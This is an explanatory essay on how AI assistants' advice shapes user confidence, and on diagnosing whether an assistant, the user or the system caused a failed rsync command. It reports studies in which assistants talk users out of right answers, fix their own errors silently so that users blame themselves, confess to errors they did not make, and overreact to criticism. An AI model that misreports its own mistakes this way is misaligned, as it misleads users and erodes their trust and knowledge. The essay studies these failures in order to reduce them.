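Confidence alignment occurs when a person's confidence in their own answers moves towards the confidence an AI expresses. In *As Confidence Aligns*, 270 people used facts such as age, occupation and education to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI, then 40 more alone, and each time said how sure they were of their own answer. The AI displayed its confidence as a percentage, which averaged about 80%. The AI was right 80% of the time, while people working alone were right about 64% of the time.

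People's average confidence moved closer to the AI's while they worked with it, and was still closer than at the start after they stopped working with it. Some people who had been more confident than the AI became less confident, and some who had been less confident became more so. It made no significant difference whether the AI gave advice, shared the decision or made it alone.

Immediate feedback on whether answers were right weakened the drift. Among people who got feedback, the gap between their confidence and the AI's in the last 40 predictions was no longer significantly different from the gap at the start.

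People's accuracy did not change significantly over the three stages, so they had no good reason to become more or less confident. At first, more accurate people were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but that relationship disappeared when the AI was introduced and did not return after it was removed. Most participants were already overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards the AI's level of confidence made their own confidence an even worse guide to their ability.

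The experiment had no group that made all 120 predictions without an AI, so practice may explain some of the increase in confidence. The AI was also a simple classifier that showed a number, and a chatbot that expresses certainty in words could have a different effect.

If someone was right and more confident than the AI, a downward drift in their confidence is misplaced self-doubt. But the researchers averaged confidence over 40 questions, so they did not show that people lost confidence in particular right answers. Their result is better evidence that working with an AI can change people's confidence without making them better or worse at the task.

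Ma and colleagues argue that people who are unsure of a right answer are more likely to swap it for wrong advice. In their first study, 94 people made more final errors when their confidence did not match their correctness. But that finding groups people who were unsure and right with people who were sure and wrong, so it does not isolate the effect of doubting a right answer.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) combined data from four experiments in which an AI argued with people about factual and reasoning questions. They estimated that an AI arguing for a wrong answer would persuade 82% of people who had the right answer and rated their confidence at 50 out of 100, and 60% of those who rated it at 90. Someone left unsure by one piece of bad advice is therefore probably easier to talk out of a right answer the next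 time.

### Surer and more often wrong

Experiments usually make people choose an answer, but real users can say they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave people that option in five experiments with 3,132 participants, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Only some participants could get advice from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash.

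The researchers chose these questions because the model almost always got them wrong. The experiments therefore show what people do when a fluent wrong answer is available, but they do not estimate how often assistants mislead people. More capable models often answered most of the questions correctly.

In one experiment, people without the AI withheld an answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people with it. Across the groups with no money at stake, accuracy was 27.5% without the AI and 9.2% with it. Only one experiment measured confidence, which averaged 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it. These figures do not all describe the same people. In the experiment that measured confidence, "I don't know" answers fell from 17% to 1%, a smaller drop because people there were more willing to guess even without the AI.

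A later experiment, which the researchers call Study 3, makes it possible to work out what the wrong answers replaced. These are the averages for people with no money at stake, with the wrong answers calculated as the remainder:

| Response | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 28% | 11% |
| "I don't know" | 32% | 2% |
| Wrong answer | 40% | 87% |

Wrong answers rose by 47 percentage points. About 30 of those points came from people who would otherwise have said they didn't know, and 17 came from people who would otherwise have answered correctly. The first group is also worse off, because someone who knows they don't know how rsync treats slashes may look it up.

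Marcoccia and colleagues did not ask participants for an answer before showing them the advice, so we can't identify any particular right answer that a participant gave up. But they assigned people to the groups at random, so both groups should have known about the same amount. People with the AI gave a third as many right answers as people without it, a relative self-reliance of about 0.33. The figure for hotel reviews was more than twice as high.

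The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but one possible reason for the gap is that the people judging hotel reviews had already committed to an answer. If writing down an answer helps people hold on to it, experiments that ask for an answer before giving advice will underestimate how much knowledge advice displaces in ordinary use. The rsync user committed to an answer by typing the command, but many people ask an assistant before they have tried anything.

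Paying people for accuracy helped a little. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Payment raised accuracy from 7% to 14% among people who saw the advice, but people who never saw it were right 27% of the time. On these averages, a paid participant would lose about 39 cents over the six questions with the AI's advice, about 4 cents without it, and nothing by answering "I don't know" to all six.

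As a group, people with access to wrong advice were more often wrong and much surer of themselves, but the experiments cannot show whether the people who lost right answers also became surer. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* found a similar rise in confidence on a more open task, planning events such as a camping trip. Its second experiment randomly assigned 300 people to receive AI advice or not, and those who received it became more confident in the AI and in themselves. The researchers had removed an important step from each of the AI's plans, and people who relied on the plans tended to miss it. Users who feel confident after taking advice may not have checked it.

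### Trusting an assistant that is always wrong

Jones and colleagues tested whether people stop listening to an assistant after it has been wrong several times in a row. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it was always right for some groups and always wrong for others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the right answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback.

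The table shows how many people adopted the AI's answer to the fifth question. The first two experiments used a question the person was unsure about, and the third used one the person had answered correctly and confidently.

| Fifth question | AI's record in the first four | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person unsure | All right | 95% | 90% |
| Person unsure | All wrong | 61% | 89% |
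| Person right and sure | All right | 67% | 38% |
| Person right and sure | All wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, people trusted an assistant that had always been wrong about as much as one that had always been right. The difference between 38% and 48% is not statistically significant. With feedback, the assistant's record strongly affected how much people trusted it.

In the first two experiments, about half of the participants initially got the fifth question wrong, so switching was often an improvement. In the version with feedback, average confidence on that question rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

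The third experiment directly measures displaced knowledge. Everyone started with a right answer and the AI argued for the wrong one, so anyone who switched gave up a correct answer. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which people kept their right answer. With feedback, it was 0.79 for people whose assistant had always been wrong and 0.33 for people whose assistant had always been right.

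Feedback therefore protects people from a bad assistant but can leave them exposed to a good assistant's rare mistakes. Most users of current assistants are probably closer to the second situation, because they have seen the advice work many times, which makes the next wrong answer more convincing, even on a subject they know well.

In the third experiment, average confidence on the fifth question fell from 95% to 81%, which hints at self-doubt too. That average includes both people who switched and people who kept the right answer, so it does not show how much the advice made those who resisted it doubt their answer.

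People did notice some of the errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when participants without feedback initially disagreed with the AI, they accepted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones. But they did not come to distrust the assistant that kept giving false answers. In the first experiment, people who got feedback rated the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% of them still took its answer to the last question. Asking users whether they trust an assistant is therefore a poor way to predict whether they will follow it.

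Conversation made the wrong answers more persuasive. In the third experiment, 42% of people switched after a conversation, compared with 17% when the AI just stated its answer. A fourth experiment compared the AI with other participants instructed to argue for an answer. In first conversations where the two sides disagreed, the AI persuaded people 83% of the time and the human advisers 50%. The human advisers were not experts, so a knowledgeable colleague might persuade more people than they did.

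These results may overstate the danger in ordinary use. The researchers instructed the AI to defend its answer, whereas a normal assistant might back down if the user objected. But a user who has lost confidence in what they knew may not object. Participants also earned nothing for being right, and Marcoccia and colleagues found that people rely less on wrong advice when they are paid.

### What a failed command tells the user

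Jones and colleagues gave people either the right answer or no feedback. They point out that feedback in real life can be vague, or can depend on so many factors that nobody can tell whether the assistant was to blame. Troubleshooting usually falls between their two conditions, because the user finds out that something failed but not why.

Even that news may reach the rsync user late. Rsync did exactly what the command specified, so it reports no error, and the user may not open the backup folder for weeks.

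The kind of feedback people get seems to matter as much as whether they get any. In *As Confidence Aligns*, people who got feedback while an AI advised them saw separate results for their first answer, the AI's answer and their final answer, and their confidence drifted less towards the AI's. Chong and colleagues' chess players saw only the result of their final move, and they lost confidence in themselves when the AI was poor. This comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments differed in other ways. A failed command is much more like the chess feedback, since it gives one result for a decision that the user and the assistant made together.

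An experiment on troubleshooting would need to give people that single result and then check whether they still held the right rule, which none of these studies did. Their findings suggest that some users would keep trusting the wrong rule, because the failure does not show that the rule is wrong, while others would lose confidence in themselves.

The user can often check easily whether their original answer was correct. They can copy a few photographs to two empty test folders, using their original command for one and the assistant's version for the other. If the original command puts the photographs in the right place, their answer was correct, which they could not have learned from the failure alone. The assistant is well placed to suggest this test because the user's first answer is still in the conversation.

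## Estimating whether the assistant, the user or the system is at fault

An assistant has no reason to suggest testing the user's original command unless it suspects its own correction. The assistant in the rsync story asked about a mistyped path, which was only one possible cause. A more careful diagnosis has four steps:

1. List the possible faults, including the assistant's own advice.
2. Weigh each fault by how often it occurs.
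3. Adjust those weights to fit what the failure looks like.
4. Choose the next check that best separates the remaining possibilities.

If the assistant leaves its own advice off the list, even strong evidence will only shift suspicion between the user and the equipment.

### The rsync failure in numbers

Bayes' rule is the standard way to adjust a probability in the light of evidence:

P(cause | evidence) = P(cause) × P(evidence | cause) / P(evidence)

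The left side is the probability of a cause given the evidence. It equals the cause's probability before the evidence was seen, multiplied by how likely that cause was to produce the evidence, and divided by the total of these products for all the causes. Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 100%.

The numbers in this example are invented. Before the user runs the command, suppose there is a 10% chance that the assistant's advice is wrong, a 5% chance that the user will make a slip and a 5% chance of a system fault, such as a loose cable. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that at most one of these can happen and that each always makes the copy fail. That leaves an 80% chance that the copy works.

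The copy fails, which rules out the possibility rated at 80%. Half of the remaining 20% was for an error by the assistant, so the probability of that error rises from 10% to 50%. The user and the system are now at 25% each.

The user then reports that the photographs are one folder too deep. Removing a trailing slash usually causes this, so we give this misplacement a probability of 0.9 if the assistant was wrong. A typing slip or a loose cable usually causes a different problem, so we give the same misplacement a probability of 0.1 in either of those cases.

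| Cause | Before the copy | After it fails | Chance of a nested folder | Product | After seeing the nested folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant wrong | 10% | 50% | 0.9 | 0.450 | 90% |
| User slip | 5% | 25% | 0.1 | 0.025 | 5% |
| System fault | 5% | 25% | 0.1 | 0.025 | 5% |

If the assistant instead puts the chance of its own error at 1% rather than 10%, which is plausible because models often miss their own errors, the probability that it caused the failure starts at 1/11, or 9%. The nested folder raises this only to 47%, with the user and the system at 26% each.

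The same evidence multiplied the odds of an assistant error by nine for both assistants, from 1:1 to 9:1 for the first and from 1:10 to 9:10 for the overconfident one. An assistant that underestimates its own error rate therefore needs much more evidence to reach the same conclusion.

There can also be more than one real fault. A user might mistype the path in a command that the assistant had already got wrong, so finding the typo would not rule out the assistant's mistake.

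### When the assistant should name its own step

The overconfident assistant has a 47% chance of being at fault, so it is slightly more likely not to be. It may still be right to mention its own step first, depending on how much harm each mistake would do.

Let p be the probability that the assistant's step caused the failure, c the cost of a false confession (admitting to an error it did not make), and b the cost of wrongly blaming the user. Naming its own step has an expected cost of c × (1 − p), and blaming the user has an expected cost of b × p. The assistant should name its own step first when the second cost is larger, which happens when

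p > c / (c + b)

If wrongly blaming the user is three times as bad as a false confession (c = 1 and b = 3), the threshold is 25%. The estimate of the assistant with the realistic error rate passes it as soon as the copy fails. The overconfident assistant's estimate is 9% at that point and passes the threshold only if the assistant learns about the nested folder. Just above the threshold, an assistant that names its own step will be wrong almost three times in four, so it should present the step as something to check, not as an established fault.

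Medical researchers worked out the same rule decades ago, though doctors have not widely used it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains Pauker and Kassirer's classic version, in which a doctor should treat a patient when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Replacing H with c and B with b gives the formula above.

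Djulbegovic and colleagues also show that the threshold depends on the values of the person deciding. A company that worried mainly about its reputation might set c at 3 and b at 1, raising the threshold to 75% and keeping the overconfident assistant quiet even after the nested folder. A wrong diagnosis mostly harms the user, so c and b should reflect the user's interests. They also depend on the task, since wrongly blaming the user does more harm if their next attempt might delete files.

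The formula compares only the assistant and the user, but blaming the user is also wrong when the system is at fault. Just after the failure, the overconfident assistant estimates a 45% chance that the user slipped, which leaves a 55% chance that blaming the user is wrong. Blaming the user therefore has an expected loss of 3 × 0.55 ≈ 1.64, compared with 0.91 for naming its own step. So an assistant below the 25% threshold may still have no good reason to blame the user, and it would do better to say that the cause is unclear and look for more evidence.

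### Choosing the next check

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) adds the option of running a test. It sets two thresholds. Doctors should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat without further tests above the upper one, and test in between.

A test is worth running only if its result could change the decision. A text from National Academies Press describes an exercise test that would put the probability of disease at 98% if the result was abnormal and 76% if it was normal. Many physicians would skip the test because they would treat the patient either way. Similarly, an assistant that is 90% sure its edit caused a nested folder needn't ask a question if the answer could only lower that to 80%.

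When the cause is less clear, some checks distinguish between the possible causes much better than others. Suppose the copy has just failed and the three possible causes have probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. An assistant that names the most likely cause without checking will be right half the time. The table shows how much each check would improve on that, assuming people make no mistakes in the last two.

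| Check | What it separates | Chance of naming the right cause afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 50% |
| Ask whether the photographs are one folder too deep | The assistant's error from the rest, imperfectly | 67.5% |
| Compare the command the user ran with the one the assistant gave | A user slip from the rest | 75% |
| Run the original and shortened commands on test folders | All three causes | 100% |

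The 67.5% is an average over two equally likely answers. If the user says yes, the probability that the assistant made the error rises to 90%. If the user says no, the best remaining guess is only 45% likely to be right.

Running both commands helps distinguish the causes because each should produce a different pair of results. If only the shortened command puts the photographs in the wrong place, the edit was the problem. If both commands work, the user probably made a slip the first time. If both fail, the system is the likely cause. The test folders have to be on the backup disk, and the user should paste the commands to avoid new typing errors. Even then, a loose cable might happen to work during the test.

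Asking the user to retype the command carefully is no better than comparing the two commands. It can reveal a typing slip, but if the command fails again, either the assistant or the system could still be at fault. Running the command again may also do damage. Rsync's `-n` option is safer because it shows what a command would do without changing any files.

### Where the starting rates could come from

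The best source for this estimate would be a record of the assistant's own past failures whose causes are known. Published tests are a rougher guide, and they rarely measure the quantity used in the calculation.

The closest match for technical help is *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 991 Reddit questions about phones, computers and lost data, and repair experts wrote a reference solution for each. Six models answered the questions, and another model, GPT-5.4 mini, scored the answers for correctness from 1 to 5.

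GPT-5.4 did best, averaging 3.37 across the English computer repair categories. A score of 3 means that an answer is partly accurate but misses important technical points. The average doesn't give an error rate, because it could come from uniformly mediocre answers or from a mix of excellent and useless ones. The grader belongs to the same model family as GPT-5.4 and may have favoured it. Newer models have overtaken GPT-5.4.

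Comparisons within the study are more useful. GPT-5.4 averaged 2.85 on the same computer questions in Bangla, so an assistant should be quicker to suspect its own mistakes in a language it handles less well. Differences between types of fault are harder to use, because the model's scores of 3.70 on firmware problems and 3.00 on startup failures come from only ten questions of one kind and five of the other.

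Rahman and colleagues also read GPT-5.4's low-scoring answers. On computer repair, it confused different kinds of failure and did not prioritize the most informative physical clues. On data recovery, it sometimes recommended risky disk repair tools before the user had copied the drive. An assistant can therefore also choose its checks badly, and some checks can destroy the data the user is trying to recover.

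#### Reading screenshots

Assistants often learn about a failure from a screenshot, which they can misread. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 text and image prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

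That 73% is a share of the errors, not the share of images that models misread. The top five models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated try and every close variant of a prompt. The researchers built the test from prompts that at least one model had already got wrong, so everyday error rates may be lower.

Other tests suggest that reading screens is a weakness. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), the best score for recognising text content was 45.3%, though its images may be harder than a typical screenshot. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, misread the visible screen in 73.1% of its failed desktop tasks. Most failures had several error labels, so misreading did not necessarily cause them. In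 one example, an agent misread a spreadsheet cell and put a formula in the "Total Hours" column instead of "Total Earned".

The evidence from the nested folder is weaker if the assistant might misread the screenshot. Suppose it misreads the folder view 20% of the time, whether or not the folder is nested. It would then report a nested folder with probability 0.74 if its advice was wrong (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) and 0.26 otherwise. Starting from 50%, such a report raises the probability that the assistant was at fault to 74%, compared with 90% if it never misread screenshots. The assistant can avoid most of this loss of evidence by asking the user to paste the list of files as text.

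#### User slips and system faults

User error rates are even harder to find. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants on telephone support problems in which the user also had to take actions, such as turning off airplane mode. Another AI model played the user, with an error rate of 16% and a critical error rate of 6%, but nobody knows whether real customers err at a similar rate.

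The study shows why a slip can be partly the assistant's fault. Success rates fell by around 20 percentage points when the assistant had to guide the user instead of operating everything itself. The study tested early models, but some users will still change the wrong setting because an instruction was unclear. An assistant that treats every departure from its instructions as the user's slip will overestimate how often users are to blame.

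In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), a study of failures reported by people running open-source language models, system faults (environment and infrastructure) made up 45.7% of the root causes. That is much higher than the 25% in the rsync example, but this language-model software is unusually fragile, and people who quickly spot their own typing mistakes have no reason to report them. The largest single problem was incompatible library versions.

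### Version mismatch

A version mismatch occurs when instructions are for one version of a program but the user has another. The user may follow every step correctly, and the instructions may have been right when they were written.

This has happened with rsync. heise online's *macOS Sequoia* reports that Apple had been shipping a version from 2006 and then replaced it with openrsync, a separate, largely compatible program. In *rsync doesn't support --log-file in Sequoia 15.4* (2025), a Mac user found that the option for writing a log file stopped working after an update. A user who correctly typed an assistant's command containing `--log-file` could still see it fail.

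A quick check is to run `rsync --version`, which prints the name "openrsync" on the updated Mac. The output also lists the program as compatible with rsync 2.6.9, a claim a forum member disputed, so an assistant that looked only at the version number could still draw the wrong conclusion.

Language models are prone to this kind of error because they learn from old material. *DSL-Bench* (2026), a test of code in specialised languages, found that models sometimes drift towards older, more familiar versions. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites earlier research in which models used outdated functions in 25% to 38% of cases across eight Python libraries. It also cites a study in which leading models succeeded on only 48% to 51% of tasks that specified a version. Giving a model the right documentation helps, but the model may not follow it.

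A program can also fail when its logic is sound. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) had models specify library versions alongside their code, and the versions they chose caused the vast majority of incompatibility failures. Some older packages failed to install because they needed a component that Python removed in version 3.12.

Whether a version mismatch is the assistant's fault depends on what it had been told. If the user had named their version and the assistant gave steps for another, the assistant is at fault. If nobody had mentioned a version, it is fairer to call the mismatch a system fault, though arguably the assistant should have asked. In either case, a mismatch should be listed as a separate cause because it is checked for and fixed differently. Its symptoms also tend to differ, since a missing menu item or an unrecognised option suggests a mismatch much more strongly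 than a nested folder does.

### A system that gathers evidence first

In *LLM-as-an-Investigator*, Marozzo and Liò (2026) built a troubleshooting system that works similarly. Their Solution Investigator Agent (SIA) asks the user up to 20 questions before it settles on a diagnosis.

SIA starts with an interview and proposes a cause. A separate process lists rival causes, gives each a weight and revises the weights after each informative answer. The list always includes "other cause", and SIA can add a new cause if it can quote an answer that supports it. A third process looks for evidence against the leading cause. When the interview and the list point to different causes, SIA asks a question that should distinguish between them.

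Suppose an apartment's water pump sometimes fails to start. One process gives the pressure switch as the likely cause, and another gives a worn capacitor, a part that helps the motor start. SIA can ask the user whether the motor hums or stays silent when it fails. A hum suggests that power is reaching the motor, which weakens the case against the switch. The capacitor may still be fine, because a mechanical obstruction could also stop the motor from turning. If the user doesn't know, the weights stay the same.

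The weights change by a formula like Bayes' rule, but one answer can shift the balance between two causes by at most a factor of two. The nested folder shifted the odds by a factor of nine, but under SIA's limit it would raise the weight on the assistant's error from 50% to only 67%. The limit stops the system from overreacting to a single answer, but it also means the system needs more answers. Marozzo and Liò do not treat the weights as true probabilities.

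The tests of SIA used 100 electrical, hydraulic and mechanical problems from solved forum threads. In the main tests, one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ran SIA, played the user and scored the diagnoses. As the user, it could reveal only what the original discussion had established before the solution. Scores from 0 to 100 measure how closely each diagnosis matched the reported solution.

| Method | Average score | Average number of questions |
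|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 67.3 | 0 |
| Reason and ask questions, without SIA's structure | 72.8 | 3.7 |
| SIA | 79.2 | 5.2 |

The 95% confidence intervals for the two methods that ask questions overlap (66.8–79.8 and 72.7–83.7), so SIA's advantage over ordinary questioning is uncertain. However, SIA also outperformed ordinary questioning with two other underlying models, by 6.2 and 7.7 points.

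SIA's score fell to 72.8 without the structured list of rival causes and to 74.0 without the search for contrary findings, but only to 78.5 without the changes to the weights. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from considering rival causes and asking questions that tell them apart, which an assistant can do without calculating anything. The arithmetic is more useful to designers, who can use it to see how far a poor starting estimate distorts a diagnosis.

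SIA diagnosed problems that people had brought to a forum, so it didn't have to account for any caused by its own earlier advice. An assistant using this method would need to add its own advice to the list of possible causes.

### Weighing what the user says

SIA counts observations, such as "The pump hums but does not start", as evidence. It may add a theory, such as "I think the non-return valve is faulty", to the list of causes, but it needs other evidence before accepting the theory.

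To test this, Marozzo and Liò ran ten cases twice, adding a plausible but wrong theory from the user the second time. The average score fell from 80 to 76, and the number of exactly correct diagnoses fell from six to five. SIA chose the user's wrong theory in two of the ten cases. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 3% to 56%. Marozzo and Liò tested only SIA on these pairs, so the test can't show whether it resists misleading theories better than an ordinary assistant.

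An assistant should be especially cautious about a user's theory of their own mistake, because people who follow bad advice often blame themselves. "I probably mistyped it" is therefore weak evidence of a typing slip. Suppose users say this 60% of the time when they did slip and 40% of the time when something else was at fault. Given the evidence from the nested folder, the remark would lower the probability of the assistant's error only from 90% to 88%.

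The assistant should treat a user's stated knowledge differently if it comes from experience. A user who says "with the slash, it went to the right place last month" is reporting an observation, even though it is about an earlier copy. The assistant should estimate how much more likely the user would be to say this if the slash matters than if it doesn't. If the remark is four times as likely, it raises the overconfident assistant's estimate of its own error from 47% to 78%. A general claim to be good with computers should count for less, because it is weak evidence about this particular rule.

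It also matters when the user said something. The slash in the user's first command is independent evidence that they knew the rule, or at least had a habit that worked. If they later agree that the slash makes no difference, they may only be repeating what the assistant told them, so the assistant should not count their agreement as support for its claim. Likewise, if the user remembers the rule only after seeing the nested folder, their recollection adds little to the evidence the folder already provides.

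An assistant does not always need to judge how reliable the user is. The slash rule is explicit in the rsync manual, for example, so an assistant that can open the manual should read it before asking the user to defend what they know.

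## Why models miss their own errors and admit to errors they did not make

An assistant will check the manual only if it suspects its earlier claim was wrong, and language models often overlook errors in their own output. They also apologise for advice that was right, especially when someone has told them it was wrong.

Correcting one of these failures can worsen the other. If a designer instructs the rsync assistant to treat every failed command as its own fault, it will admit that removing the slash was a mistake, but it will also apologise for typing slips and loose cables. If the designer instead tells it to stand by its advice, it will stop making false confessions, but it will also stop admitting the mistake with the slash. Setting a threshold for when the assistant should name its own step as the cause does not solve this, because the threshold is only as reliable as the assistant's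 estimate of its own fault.

### Errors a model would catch in someone else's work

A model may miss an error because it doesn't know the right answer, or because it fails to use what it knows. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these causes by putting the same error in different places. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model must continue its own reply from the opening words "The answer is 3".

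Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and measures it as 1 minus the ratio of the model's success rate on its own errors to its success rate on the user's. A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 20% of its own has a blind spot of 1 − 20/80 = 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Training data may explain much of this. Words such as "wait" and "however", which often introduce a correction, hardly appeared in most of the ordinary training conversations Tsui examined. They were common in data for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

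Tsui planted those errors, however. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors they had really made when those errors were presented as someone else's. They may not have known that the rest were errors. If the rsync assistant learned the slash rule wrongly, it will probably accept the wrong rule from a user too.

### Changing only the label

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested whether a label alone could make a model reject a false statement. Chat software gives a model its conversation as a series of messages, each labelled with a role such as user, tool or the model itself. The experiment went as follows:

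1. The researchers gave a model a problem and recorded its reasoning.
2. They inserted a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, as one of the model's own thoughts.
3. They let the model continue for two turns and kept only the problems where it did not correct the statement.
4. They asked the model to audit its reasoning and name any wrong result. In some conditions they first repeated the false statement, word for word, as a user's message, a calculator's result or an entry in the system's memory.
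5. Another model judged whether the reply explicitly identified the statement as wrong.

The table gives the share of replies that did so in three of the twelve combinations of model and task.

| Model and task | Own thought only | Repeated as user message | Repeated as tool result | Repeated as memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
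| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |

At least one outside label produced a significant improvement in ten of the twelve combinations, and the best label raised the rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points. Each figure comes from only 30 problems, so the 95% confidence interval around Claude's 53% runs from about 36% to 70%, but the largest differences are still far too big to be due to chance. The rates are a poor guide to how often models miss errors in everyday use, because the researchers selected problems where the model had already missed an error.

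Repeating the statement might have helped just by drawing attention to it. To check, Chen and colleagues repeated it as another of the model's own thoughts. For Qwen2.5-72B on arithmetic, this raised the rate of explicit correction from 17% to only 23%, compared with 70% for the memory label. General warnings did no better, and telling the model that its previous thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate to 3%.

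The researchers suggest that training gives models plenty of practice in responding to other people's claims but little in picking out one of their own to reject. This explanation fits the behaviour, but they looked for a matching signal in the final layer of one model and could not use it to predict which errors the model would correct.

### Corrections that nobody mentions

Models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the false statement. When asked only for an audit, Qwen2.5-72B answered 77% of the arithmetic problems correctly but flagged the error in just 17%. Llama-3.3-70B answered 70% correctly and flagged the error in none. Changing the label had no significant effect on final answers, so its main benefit was getting the model to say that something had been wrong.

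A silent correction may not matter to someone who only wants the answer to a sum, but an rsync user should care, because it can leave them blaming themselves. Suppose that after the photographs end up in the wrong place, the assistant writes "Try `rsync -a photos/ /backup/photos`", the same command the user typed at the beginning, and this time it works. The assistant has never withdrawn its claim that the slash makes no difference, and it has already asked about a typing mistake, so the user will naturally conclude that they mistyped something and have now got it right.

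A careful user might compare the two commands and notice the slash, but people often paste commands without studying them. The conversation would also pass any test that checked only whether the last command worked.

Chen and colleagues planted errors in the model's reasoning, which users often don't see, so their figures may not apply to advice an assistant has already given. In Tsui's study, the errors were in the reply itself, and models often failed to correct those too.

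### Sticking to an answer and overreacting to criticism

An assistant can hold on to its answer too firmly and also give it up too easily when challenged. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports both tendencies in the same model, Gemma 3 12B.

Researchers asked a language model to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. Then they gave it advice, supposedly from another language model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%, and asked for a final answer. The advice agreed, disagreed or was blanked out. They sometimes showed the model its first answer and sometimes replaced that answer with "xx". They measured the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave each option and used Bayes' rule to calculate how confident it should have been after the advice.

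| Measure | First answer visible | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer, all advice | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Changed its answer when the adviser disagreed | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Confidence in its first answer, advice blanked out | 21 points too high | About right |
| Confidence in its first answer when the adviser disagreed | 9 points too high | 30 points too low |

Seeing its own answer made Gemma more confident, even though the answer gave it no new information. This happened only when Gemma took the answer to be its own. When the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model, Gemma changed it 33.2% of the time, about as often as when the answer was hidden.

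The model also gave criticism too much weight. With its first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule after disagreement, but only about 1.1 times as far after agreement. Suppose it is 80% sure and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Its confidence should fall to 63% (0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7)), so it should keep its answer. A fall 2.58 times as large would take its confidence to about 37%, and it would switch.

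On a two-choice question, advice that is 50% accurate is no better than a coin toss. Gemma still usually changed its answer when such advice disagreed with it, if its first answer was hidden and its confidence in that answer had been below about 77%.

Hiding the answer removed the undue confidence, which had been limiting the overreaction. When both were present, they partly cancelled out, leaving confidence only 9 points too high on average. An assistant that no longer favours its own advice could therefore become more likely to abandon good advice when a user complains.

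GPT-4o and o1-preview also favoured answers that were visibly their own. However, the experiments used multiple-choice questions and an invented adviser, so a frustrated user might affect a model differently.

### Admitting that a right answer is wrong

*Creativity or Brute Force?* (Han, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested six models in a way that strongly encouraged false confession. For each of 14 difficult brainteasers that OpenAI's o3 had got wrong, the models saw two solutions, one labelled "your solution" and the other "correct solution". They had to find the errors in "their" solution.

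When the labels were accurate, the models generally admitted the error, although some could not locate it. The researchers then swapped the labels, presenting the correct human solution as the model's own and o3's flawed solution as the correct answer. The models accepted that the correct solution was wrong over 60% of the time.

On one puzzle, the DeepSeek chat model criticized whichever solution was labelled as its own. The puzzle was to make the number 5 using only two 2s and any mathematical symbols. The human solution is √(.2⁻²), which works because .2⁻² is 25. When this was labelled "your solution", the model objected that ".2" contains an implied zero and that whole numbers would be better. The other solution puts the 2s together to make 22, takes the square root and rounds up. When that one had the label, the model objected that writing 22 "implicitly" uses more than two 2s.

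The puzzle is a debatable test case, since rounding up √22 gives 5 and the rules seem to allow it. The prompt also stated which solution was correct and asked only for errors, so a model could respond correctly only by rejecting its instructions. The 60% is a rough figure because it comes from 14 puzzles. It was also measured under pressure, so ordinary complaints may produce fewer false confessions.

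Still, when a model confesses this readily, its confession is very weak evidence that it was wrong. Suppose an assistant admits fault every time it is wrong and 60% of the time when it is right. If there was a 50% chance that it was wrong, its admission raises that only to 1/1.6, or about 63%. When a user says "your command broke my backup" and gets an apology, the apology is mostly a reaction to the complaint rather than evidence that the command was at fault.

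Models also sometimes replace right answers with wrong ones when asked to correct their work, according to research cited in *Cross-Context Review* (2026).

### Agreeing with whatever the user believes

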